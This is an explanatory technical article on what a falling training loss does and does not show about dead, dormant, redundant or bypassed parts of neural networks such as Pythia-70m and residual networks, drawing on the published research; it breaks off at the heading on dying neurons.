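# Does a falling training loss show that every part of a neural network is used?

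## What does it mean for part of a network to be used?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. To train the network, a program gives it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the error. The program repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. The training loss is the average error over the training examples, and engineers take a falling loss as a sign that training is going well.

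The loss is a single number for the whole network, so it can fall while some parts do nothing. How often that happens depends on what "doing nothing" means. Researchers use the same few words ("used", "active", "alive") for quite different standards, so a part can meet one standard and fail another.

### A small transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that stacks many similar layers. Our running example is Pythia-70m, a small transformer from the research group EleutherAI. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the actual next token had probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of the geometry inside language models, puts Pythia's vocabulary at 50,254 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over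 all of them would have a loss of ln 50,254, or about 10.8 nats per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of 512 numbers, its embedding, which then passes through six layers; *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives these sizes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write what a layer does as

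h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_(ℓ−1) is what comes into layer ℓ and F_ℓ is everything the layer computes. The bare h_(ℓ−1) on the right is the skip connection: it carries the layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Since every layer only adds, the list of numbers at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer one more matrix turns the sum into scores for the next token. There is thus a direct path from the embedding to the output that goes through no layer at all, and along it a model can still learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack").

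A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions over that position and the earlier ones, takes an average of their "value" vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. Heads in Pythia-70m have size 64, which makes eight per layer and 48 in all. The feed-forward block consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers, so 2,048 per layer here. Neuron j computes

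a_j = act(x · w_j)

from the block's input x and its own incoming weights w_j, then adds a_j times a fixed vector v_j, its outgoing weights, to the stream. The number a_j is the neuron's activation. The function act differs between models; a common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Some larger models replace the feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

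*Weight Patching* (2026) takes heads and neurons as its basic units because each adds a separate term to the stream. Each can therefore be switched off individually. Below, "component" means any part that can be switched off this way, whether a neuron, a head, an expert or a whole layer.

Training needs one more idea. After computing the loss, the program works backwards through the same operations and finds, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight grew. These rates are the gradient. An optimizer then takes a step, moving each weight against its gradient. For the neuron above, with g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that point, the chain rule gives

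- for the incoming weights: (g · v_j) × act′(x · w_j) × x
- for the outgoing weights: a_j × g

summed over tokens. A ReLU has slope zero wherever its output is zero. So if x · w_j is negative on every token, both lines vanish.

### Seven senses of "used"

In the weakest sense, a component is "used" if some chain of operations leads from its weights to the loss. Programmers can leave a component unconnected by accident, for instance by defining a layer and forgetting to call it. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, has an option that searches for unconnected weights when a run is spread over several machines. A user's forum thread, *Question about distributed data parallel*, quotes the option's description.

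A component can be connected to the rest of the network and still have a gradient of exactly zero, as happens to a ReLU neuron whose input is negative on every token. PyTorch's documentation distinguishes this case from a weight with no gradient at all, which the optimizer skips. When the gradient is zero, the optimizer still takes a step on the weight.

A component can receive gradient and still fail to be updated. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found this in models that control robots. Several popular training recipes store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant bits. If a step is smaller than 1/512 of the weight, rounding returns the old weight. In Singh's runs, at least 79% of the updates to weights in this format disappeared, with no error message. In one comparison at a low learning rate,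 the loss still fell to 0.25, compared with 0.19 for a run that kept a full-precision copy of the weights. The robot succeeded on 5.1% of tries without the copy and 80.9% with it.

Weights can also move when their current gradient is zero. The common optimizer Adam updates weights using a running average of past gradients. In another forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a user sets a gradient to zero and the weight still moves from −2.61 to −3.19. The *AdamW* variant in PyTorch also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A changed weight is therefore poor evidence that the component learned anything.

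The next meaning of "used" is that a part's output varies with the input. A neuron whose activation is 3.0 on every token doesn't meet this standard. Its slope is not zero, so the optimizer may keep adjusting it throughout training, but it adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text is. Many attention heads come close to this. They put most of their attention on the first token, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes what they then add as nearly identical across positions and inputs.

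A component whose output is nearly constant can still matter to a network. The standard test is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measuring what changes. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest version, setting the activations of chosen neurons to zero and leaving all others unchanged. Sun and colleagues ablated four huge, almost constant numbers in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero increased the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The model needed the constants but not their small variations, so whether the four numbers count as "used" depends on whether the test replaces them with zero or with their averages.

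So the seven senses are ordered only roughly from weak to strong, and a component can satisfy a later one without satisfying an earlier one. The clearest example is in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026), where game-playing agents process the screen through three layers whose random weights never change. Those layers are unused in the senses that concern training, but all of an agent's information about the screen passes through them, and some of these agents reached expert play at Pong.

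A signal can vary without changing the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny network, with weights set by hand, that adds three numbers i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the whole sum. The output weights are 0 for the first two units and 1 for the third. A simple classifier trained on the first unit would recover i + j perfectly, even though that unit has no effect on the output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites work from 2021 which found that, in language models too, how well a classifier can extract a property is weak evidence of whether the model relies on it.

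Large weights don't show that part of a network is used, either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* studies a two-layer transformer in which two heads have weights of ordinary size, but ablating either one changes the measured loss by less than 0.0001.

Some components change the output for the worse. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces language models' mistakes in closing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. On the inputs where they mislead the model, such components are active and have an effect, and the loss would be lower without them. Hence the stricter sense, lowering the loss. For a component c and a set of inputs D, let

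Δ(c, D) = (loss on D without c) − (loss on D with c)

The component is functionally used on D if Δ is above zero.

In the strongest sense, a part is used only if the rest of the network can't replace it. A part can lower the loss without meeting this standard, as an example with two identical heads shows. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible, and the correct one's score is higher by 2, with each head contributing 1. Removing one head raises the loss from ln(1 + e^−2), about 0.13 nats, to ln(1 + e^−1), about 0.31, so each head lowers the loss. But doubling the remaining head's output weights brings the loss back to 0.13, so neither head is irreplaceable.

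If we change the example so that a later layer caps the combined signal at 1, removing either head alone leaves the loss at 0.31, while removing both raises it to 0.69. Neither head is functionally used when tested alone, even though the model depends on the pair. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* calls the change in loss under ablation the only reliable test of importance. That claim seems too strong, at least when components are removed one at a time.

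### Dead, dormant, redundant, bypassed

These examples illustrate two common labels for idle parts. A component is redundant if another component also does its work or would take it over. The identical heads are redundant in this sense, both with and without the cap. A run of layers is a bypassed segment if the useful signal goes around it through a skip connection. In the layer equation, F_ℓ then contributes nothing that later layers need, while h_(ℓ−1) passes on intact. Without the skip connection, a layer that output nothing would cut the signal off.

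"Dead" and "dormant" are harder to distinguish. Norton calls a ReLU dead if it outputs zero for every example the network receives. It then gets no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. This holds strictly in Norton's agents, where the layer's inputs come from frozen weights. In a transformer, the earlier layers are also training, and changes in them can shift an inactive neuron's inputs enough to make it active again. More broadly, a component is dead if it gives no useful signal on any input tested and gets almost no updates in training. It is dormant if it is inactive on the current inputs but can become active on others, or once another component is removed.

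Researchers often use "dormant" more narrowly, for a neuron whose average output is very small compared with the rest of its layer. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it this way, with an adjustable threshold. A neuron can meet that definition while training is still changing it. In *PRIME* (2026), Qiu, He and colleagues trained a network to steer a team of drones and measured both the outputs and the gradients of its neurons. In one layer, about 45% of the neurons had very small outputs, but only about 17% had a negligible gradient.

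A unit counted as "alive" is not necessarily used, either. Norton checked this by silencing the units counted as alive, which should ruin an agent's play, and then the units counted as dead, which should not affect it. The check failed in three experiments. For attention heads, there is no single accepted measure of inactivity. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve measures, some based on where a head's attention goes and others on the size of its output. When each measure was set to flag about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, even the two that agreed most shared only 58% of all the heads that either one flagged.

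Each of these labels depends on the inputs used to test it. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a head in Llama 2-7B that does almost nothing on Wikipedia text. Zeroing it barely changes the loss there but raises the loss markedly on computer code. Someone who tested it only on encyclopedia articles would have called it idle. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) measures the effect of this kind of error. A unit that matters in one task out of twenty looks useless during the other nineteen. A network that set such units aside but allowed them to return scored 1.2 to 4.6 points higher on the rare material than one that removed them permanently.

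Testing on more data gives stronger evidence that a seemingly dead neuron or feature is unused, but doesn't prove it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that a count over a single batch often marks rare features as dead, so it counts over ten to fifty million tokens instead. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons that never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, but noted that these might respond to patterns too rare to appear in that sample. Sometimes the choice of inputs makes little difference. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a new optimizer, compared mathematics, code and ordinary prose in the language model Rnj-1 and found that over 99% of the neurons that were dead on one were dead on all three.

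Suppose the loss of the small transformer falls from 10.8 nats to 3. A component could count as "used" if it is connected to the loss, receives gradient, gets updated, produces a varying signal, changes the output, lowers the loss or is irreplaceable. For each of these meanings, the question is which of the six layers, 48 heads and 12,288 neurons the fall in loss shows to be used, and on which inputs.

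## What does a fall in training loss prove about the parts?

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how little a falling loss can prove. Let

y = ax + v · ReLU(x − 10)

The target is 3x, the inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the loss is the average squared error. On this range, x − 10 is at most −9, so the ReLU outputs zero on every input. The error is therefore (a − 3)x, and because x² averages 1/3, the loss is (a − 3)²/3.

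Suppose training starts at a = 0, where the loss is 3. The gradient for a is 2(a − 3)/3, so with a learning rate of 0.3 each step closes a fifth of the gap between a and 3. The loss falls to 0.035 after ten steps and 0.0004 after twenty, and it approaches zero. The gradient for v is twice the average of the error times the ReLU's output. It is zero at every step because the ReLU outputs zero on every training input. The loss curve would be exactly the same if v were 5 or 5,000, or if the model had a million more units like this one. These changes would affect the output only for inputs above 10. At x = 20 the right answer is 60, but a fully trained model with v = 5 outputs 110.

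### A sum with room for zeros

Real networks have many more parts, but the arithmetic is similar. Plain gradient descent moves every weight by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate. Sort the weights into components, and let g_c be the list of gradients for the weights in component c. For a small step, the change in loss is about

ΔL ≈ −η (‖g_1‖² + ‖g_2‖² + … + ‖g_C‖²)

where ‖g_c‖² is the sum of the squares of those gradients. None of these terms can be negative. If the loss falls, at least one of them is above zero, but any number of the others can be zero. When the loss of Pythia-70m drops by 0.001 nats in one step, all 12,288 neurons may have contributed, or one, or none, with the embedding responsible for the whole drop.

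The formula assumes that each update points straight against the gradient of the full training loss. But each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of that gradient, and optimizers such as Adam average and rescale it. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore writes the first-order change in loss as the product of the update's size, the gradient's size, and the cosine of the angle between them. The same product, computed for a single component, gives that component's share of the change. This share can be positive, so some components may be raising the loss while the total falls.

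A zero term doesn't show that a component is unused, either. In the toy model, the gradient for *a* is also zero once *a* reaches 3, but every prediction still depends on it.

How far the weights move during training doesn't by itself show which movements lowered the loss. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked the weights of Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. While the loss fell smoothly, the attention weights grew fast in some layers and slowly in others, and the incoming feed-forward weights of the first layer ended up much closer to their starting values than those of the other layers.

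### Splitting the fall among the weights

To find that out, one can multiply each weight's movement by its gradient and add up the products over the whole of training. Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA* (2019), did this and called the method Loss Change Allocation. It starts from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If θ is the list of all weights, which training carries from θ_0 to θ_T, then

L(θ_T) − L(θ_0) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

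where the integral runs along the path that training took. The dot product is a sum over weights, so the integral splits into one share per weight:

share of weight i = ∫ (∂L/∂θ_i) dθ_i

A negative share means the weight's movements lowered the loss on balance. The shares are in the same units as the loss and add up to its total change. In the toy model, a's share is −3 and v's is 0.

Training moves in finite steps across a curved loss surface, so using only the gradient at the start of each step gives errors. Lan and colleagues averaged the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step, giving the middle one four times the weight of each of the others. They divided steps into smaller pieces until the error per step was below 0.001. They computed every gradient on the entire training set instead of a batch, which is slow, and studied only small image classifiers. A three-layer fully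 connected network and LeNet, an early convolutional network, learned to read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). ResNet-20 and AllCNN learned to label small photographs (CIFAR-10).

At a typical step, slightly more than half of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss. The share ranged from 50.2% for AllCNN trained with Adam to 57.8% for the fully connected network trained by gradient descent with momentum. Most weights lowered the loss in about half of the steps and raised it in the other half, so no group of weights was permanently useful. In ResNet-20, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

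The fully connected network also contained a real version of the toy ReLU. The training loss fell even though about 20% of the network's weights had no effect. Most of these weights were attached to pixels that are blank in every MNIST image, so they always multiplied zero.

Over ten runs of ResNet-20 trained by gradient descent, changes to the first and last layers raised the training loss on balance, while changes to every other layer lowered it. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final training loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because the neighboring layers then contributed less to reducing the loss.

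Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates came too late. With the usual momentum of 0.9, an update relies on gradients that are nine steps old on average. As they reduced the momentum of the last layer alone, its contribution changed almost linearly from raising the loss to lowering it, and neighboring layers began to raise the loss instead. A layer's measured contribution therefore depends partly on the timing of its updates relative to those of other layers.

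So a positive share is a poor reason to call a layer useless. Every prediction of ResNet-20 passes through the last layer. Loss Change Allocation measures how much a part's *changes* lowered the loss, while Δ(c, D) measures how much worse the finished network would do without the part. A frozen layer never changes, so its share is always zero, but in Norton's game-playing agents all of the agent's observations passed through frozen layers.

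Each weight's share of the credit for the fall in loss also depends on the path the weights take during training. For example, if the loss is (a + b − 1)² and weights a and b both go from 0 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1 to 0. If they move together, each gets half the credit. If a moves first, it gets 0.75 and b gets 0.25, even though the final model is the same.

*Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) later applied the method to translation models, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) changed it to follow single examples along chosen directions in weight space. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give the most complete version so far in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Their formula exactly splits the loss change under AdamW into contributions from each training sequence, from momentum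 and from weight decay, then splits each of these by layer. They point out that large contributions from different layers can have opposite signs and cancel in the total.

Eichin and colleagues used the formula on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, where it was no longer exact. Because EleutherAI had not published the optimizer's internal state, the researchers left out momentum, estimated how Adam would have scaled the updates, and simulated one update at each saved checkpoint. A causal test still supported the result. Intervening on a small set of weights that the split had identified as influential early in training, mostly in the lower layers, removed memorized passages from the final model. The split alone would not have shown that the finished model relied on those weights.

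### Where a low loss does prove something

A low enough loss can rule out some kinds of failure. In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. If no head works, the output at a position depends only on the token there and, in models that add position to the embedding, on the position's number. Call this combination s. Whenever s occurs, the model has to give the same probabilities q(x|s) to each possible next token x. If p(x|s) is how often x really follows s, the average loss is

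L = H(X|s) + the average over s of KL(p‖q)

The first term is the conditional entropy H(X|s), the average of −ln p. It is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows s and all the true frequencies. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q in place of p, and it is never negative. A model without working attention therefore can't have a loss below H(X|s). If the measured loss is lower, the model is using information from earlier positions, so at least some of its attention works.

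*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) gives these entropies for the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. The unigram entropy, for single tokens, is 2.89 bits (2.00 nats) per byte of text. The bigram entropy, for the next token given the current one, is 2.04 bits (1.41 nats) per byte. Pythia models use position only inside attention, so the bigram entropy is the lowest loss a Pythia model could reach without working heads. A loss of 3.0 nats per token on the same text is below that limit if the average token is longer than about 2.1 bytes, which is safe to assume for a vocabulary of words and word pieces. So if our small transformer reaches 3.0, some of its 48 heads are contributing to its predictions.

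Most of the fall doesn't require attention, though. At three bytes per token, a model that predicts each token from only the previous one can reach a loss of 4.2 nats at best. Training lowers the loss from about 10.8 nats to 3.0, and in principle 6.6 nats of that 7.8-nat fall could happen with every attention head dead.

Language models do seem to learn roughly in this order, with simple token frequencies first and more complicated patterns later. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text that matched the Pile only in its unigram or bigram frequencies. The models' loss on this text reached a low between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000 as they came to rely on more complicated patterns. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked a two-layer language model and found that its predictions were closest to the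 bigram frequencies around step 900, within 0.3 nats of the bigram entropy. Heads that attend to the previous token took shape only from about step 6,500. Induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, followed from about step 8,500. Even before these heads took shape, they had begun to share parts of the residual stream without measurably changing the outputs, so a loss curve can fail to show that useful structure is starting to form, as well as that it is absent.

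The level of the training loss doesn't show which attention heads contribute to it. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a simplified transformer has two heads in its first layer. Partway through training, the loss stays flat for a long time while both heads attend to the previous token, although one such head would supply the same information. Later the second head shifts to the token before that, and the loss drops. During the flat stretch, the loss didn't show whether one head or both were useful.

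In theory, the loss has further floors that depend on how much context a model uses. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines H_n as the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. A model that uses only those n tokens cannot have a loss below H_n, and H_n falls as n grows. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses the same limit for models built on short runs of tokens. A loss below H_2 would prove that a model uses at least three tokens of context.

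H_n is hard to measure beyond the first few values of n. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples, so most long contexts occur once or never. Cagnetta and colleagues call direct counting infeasible and use the losses of well-trained models instead. These losses are upper bounds on H_n, so a model's loss can be below the bound without being below H_n. The values of H_n also get closer together as n grows. On Wikipedia text, the distance between H_n and its limit shrinks roughly as n^−0.265, so doubling the context removes only about 17% of what remains.

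Entropy sets no such lower bound on the loss when feed-forward neurons are switched off, because they work within a single position and switching them off takes no input away from the model. Transformers also have skip connections, which carry information past a dead layer. Without them, one dead layer would cut the output off from the input and keep the loss at or above the unigram entropy.

### How faint is the sign of dead capacity?

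Dead parts should still cost something, because a model with fewer working weights usually ends up with a higher loss. Scaling laws give a way to estimate the cost. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion weights that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

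Some of the original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Their corrected values, with the unrounded originals in parentheses, are E = 1.8172 (1.6934), A = 482.01 (406.4), α = 0.3478 (0.3392), B = 2085.43 (410.7) and β = 0.3658 (0.2849). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviewed these corrections and concluded that the law's practical advice on balancing model size against data holds up.

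If dead weights act as if they were absent, the formula can treat a 70-billion-weight model with half its weights dead as a 35-billion-weight model with none dead, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, A/N^α is 0.0815 for the full model and 0.1037 for the half-dead one, so the predicted loss rises by 0.022 nats, from 1.974 to 1.996. The original constants give a lower starting loss, 1.921, but almost the same rise, 0.023 nats.

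| Share of the 70 billion weights that is dead | Rise in loss, corrected constants (nats) | Rise in loss, original constants (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 0.0030 | 0.0031 |
| 50% | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.101 |

A rise of 0.022 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 13.6%. But by the same formula, the remaining 35 billion weights would have to be trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to make up the difference.

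The assumption behind the table could be wrong in either direction. The Chinchilla law describes models with sensible proportions. If half of the layers were dead, the rest would form an unusually wide and shallow network, which might do worse than a well-designed model with 35 billion parameters. But weights that died late in training may have first helped the others learn, in which case the remaining network might do better than such a model.

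There is also the matter of scale, since the largest models behind the fit had about 16 billion weights. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted a newer formula in which model size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

with k about 0.41. Their constants give a rise of about 0.03 nats for the half-dead model of 70 billion, although that stretches a fit on models of up to one billion weights very far. For a model of 1.7 billion trained on 300 billion tokens, they give about 0.10. Dead capacity is easier to see in small models.

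Whether anyone would notice 0.022 nats depends on how much the loss varies for other reasons. Changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, changes the loss. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-weight model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, and up to three times as much at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a 300-million-weight model trained on a small dataset. The figures in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that two runs of a 124-million-weight model differ by 0.011 to 0.016 nats on average over the course of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty runs at five model sizes and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few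 outlier seeds.

All of these models have fewer than half a billion weights, and the noise may be different at 70 billion. If it is similar, someone could probably detect that half of the weights were dead by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that has no dead weights. If a tenth were dead, the loss would be 0.003 nats higher, which is about one standard deviation in the least noisy of these experiments.

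Developers rarely have an otherwise identical model with every part working, so they compare against a loss predicted from smaller runs, which adds its own error. When Ajroldi and colleagues predicted the loss of their 1.7-billion-weight models from smaller ones, the typical error was 0.0174 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 with the newer one. The Chinchilla error is nearly as large as the whole effect of disabling half of a 70-billion-weight model. Predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the runs used to fit them. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. The formula had described the full dataset well, but the refitted version predicted the higher-compute runs poorly, and increasingly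 so as the gap in compute grew.

More accurate predictions of the loss exist, but they may not show whether every part of the model is used. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) predicts a loss of 2.066 for a 4-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens, and the actual loss was 2.070. The prediction is based on the same model's results up to 120 billion tokens. If part of the model had been dead from the start, those early results would already have reflected the damage, and the prediction would have been just as accurate.

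The same problem affects predictions across model sizes. Suppose that a fraction f of the weights is dead in every model of a series, perhaps because of the optimizer (Muon, for example, can kill neurons). The working weights then number (1 − f)N, and the size term becomes

A / ((1 − f)N)^α = A(1 − f)^−α / N^α

If the same fraction of weights were dead in every model, the formula would keep its form with a larger A, so it would fit the data and predict the next model's loss exactly as well. If half of the weights were dead, A would be 27% higher than if every weight were used. That difference is about the same size as the 26% standard error in the estimate of A by Besiroglu and colleagues.

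## How can a network train well around a dead segment?

A network can have many dead weights without a noticeably higher loss. The effect of a whole dead layer depends on how the layers are connected. In some designs, one dead layer stops nearly all learning, while in others the rest of the network can still learn.

### Products and sums

In a plain chain, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it:

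h_ℓ = f_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

Let J_ℓ be the Jacobian of layer ℓ, a table of how fast each number in its output changes with each number in its input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's input is

(gradient at the output) × J_L × J_(L−1) × … × J_1

Suppose every ReLU in layer k outputs zero on every training example. Then J_k contains only zeros, the product is zero, and the layers below k get no gradient. Layer k's own weights get none either, as with any dead ReLU. The layers above k receive the same input on every example, so they can learn only a constant prediction. On MNIST, where the ten digits are about equally common, the best constant prediction has a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If a plain chain reaches a lower loss, every layer must be passing on some information about the image.

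That doesn't show that every layer has learned something, because fixed random layers also pass on information, as in Norton's game-playing agents. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how much information such layers pass on. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to see what information they hold. In an untrained small convolutional network for MNIST, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers.

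How likely is a chain to be dead from the start? Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, answered this for ReLU networks. If the random starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, a neuron has an even chance of outputting zero on any given input. All n neurons in a layer do so with probability 2^−n, so the input gets through k layers with probability

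(1 − 2^−n)^k

The network is alive if at least one input gets through, so this is a lower bound on its chance of being alive. For 50 layers, the bound is 4% with four neurons per layer, 82% with eight and 99.9% with sixteen. Only very narrow chains are at much risk of starting out dead.

With a skip connection around each layer, h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)), where F_ℓ is called the residual branch. If J_ℓ now stands for the Jacobian of the branch alone, each factor in the product becomes I + J_ℓ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. A dead branch has J_ℓ = 0 and contributes a factor of I. The forward signal and the backward gradient both pass it unchanged.

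For example, ten layers in a plain chain, each handling a single number with a slope of 0.1, multiply the gradient by 0.1^10, or one ten-billionth. With a skip connection around each layer, the factor is 1.1^10, about 2.6. If one layer dies, the factor falls to zero in the plain chain but only to 1.1^9, about 2.4, with skip connections.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the general form. They add up the branches between layer ℓ and the output and get

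gradient at h_ℓ = (gradient at h_L) × (1 + the combined slope of the branches in between)

The 1 comes from the skip connections. The gradient could vanish only if the second term were −1 on every example in a batch, which is unlikely. Kaiming He and colleagues conclude that the gradient does not vanish even if the weights are arbitrarily small.

However, their formula gives the gradient at a point in the residual stream, not the gradient of a branch's own weights. The stream can carry a strong gradient past a dead branch whose weights receive none, so an engineer who logged gradients only along the stream would not detect the dead branch.

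For this to work, the skip path has to carry the signal unchanged. He and colleagues got an error of 6.61% on CIFAR-10 with a network of 110 layers in 54 blocks. Training failed when they halved the signal on every skip connection, and also when they removed the skips. Halving a signal 54 times leaves less than a trillionth of it. *Transforming Rank* (2026) adds that skip connections preserve the gradient's rank, the number of independent directions in which it varies, as well as its size. A gradient loses rank as it goes through many branches, while the skip path keeps all of its directions.

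### A network with half its layers idle

Alain and Bengio built a network that trained around a dead segment. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, far more than MNIST needs, and they chose this depth because they expected such a network to fail to train. They then added one long skip connection that bypassed the first half of the layers, which allowed ordinary gradient descent to train the network.

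They expected the second half to become useful first, and did not know whether the first half would follow. To find out, they put a probe on every layer to predict the digit from that layer's activations. They blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the network so that the probes couldn't affect training. After 2,000 batches, the probes showed that the first half was still unused. No useful signal was passing through it, although its weights were not zero. For images of 784 pixels, that half holds more than a million weights, about half of the total.

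The product of Jacobians suggests why the first half stayed idle. The skip connection gave the second half direct access to the image, so that half could train as a 64-layer network. But it did not shorten the route from the loss to the first layer, whose gradient still had to pass through 127 other layers, just as in the network without the skip. The layers at the end of the first half were closer to the loss and probably got more gradient, but their input had already gone through some sixty random layers, which may have left little of the image in it. Dead neurons at the start of training are an unlikely cause. If the units were ReLUs, the chance that a network this wide starts out dead is below 2^−121 by Rister and Rubin's bound.

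The network was contrived, and a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Longer training might also have made the first half useful. Even so, the loss fell while the probes found no useful signal in half of the network. Neither the loss curve alone nor a check for weights equal to zero would have revealed the problem.

### Many short paths

Most modern networks have a skip connection around every block instead of one long one. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, describe such a network as a collection of paths. Written out for three blocks, the output is

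h_3 = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0)) + F_3(h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_0 + F_1(h_0)))

At each block the signal can go through the branch or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths. Pythia-70m has six layers and therefore 64 paths. If one layer is dead, the 32 paths through it are lost and the other 32 remain. A plain chain has only one path through its layers, so a single dead layer would remove it.

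Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from trained networks. In a 15-layer version of VGG, an image classifier without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, so that some blocks received inputs from the wrong stage of processing, the error rose gradually with the amount of shuffling.

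A block that can be deleted without much harm may contribute a little or be redundant, rather than dead. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks at once, the error rose to around 20%, from 6.10% for the full network. So at least some of those ten were useful, even though deleting almost any one of them alone would do little harm.

They also measured which paths carry the gradient. More than 95% of paths go through the branches of 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks. But the gradient along a path shrinks exponentially with the number of branches it goes through, so almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A dead block removes a smaller share of short paths than of long ones. It removes 10 in 54 of the paths through ten branches, but 30 in 54 of those through thirty.

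As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the original network's 6.10%. The experiment shows that training doesn't require signals to go through many blocks in a row. But it doesn't show how many blocks the network needs, because the selection changed with every batch and all 54 blocks got trained.

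### Dying neurons

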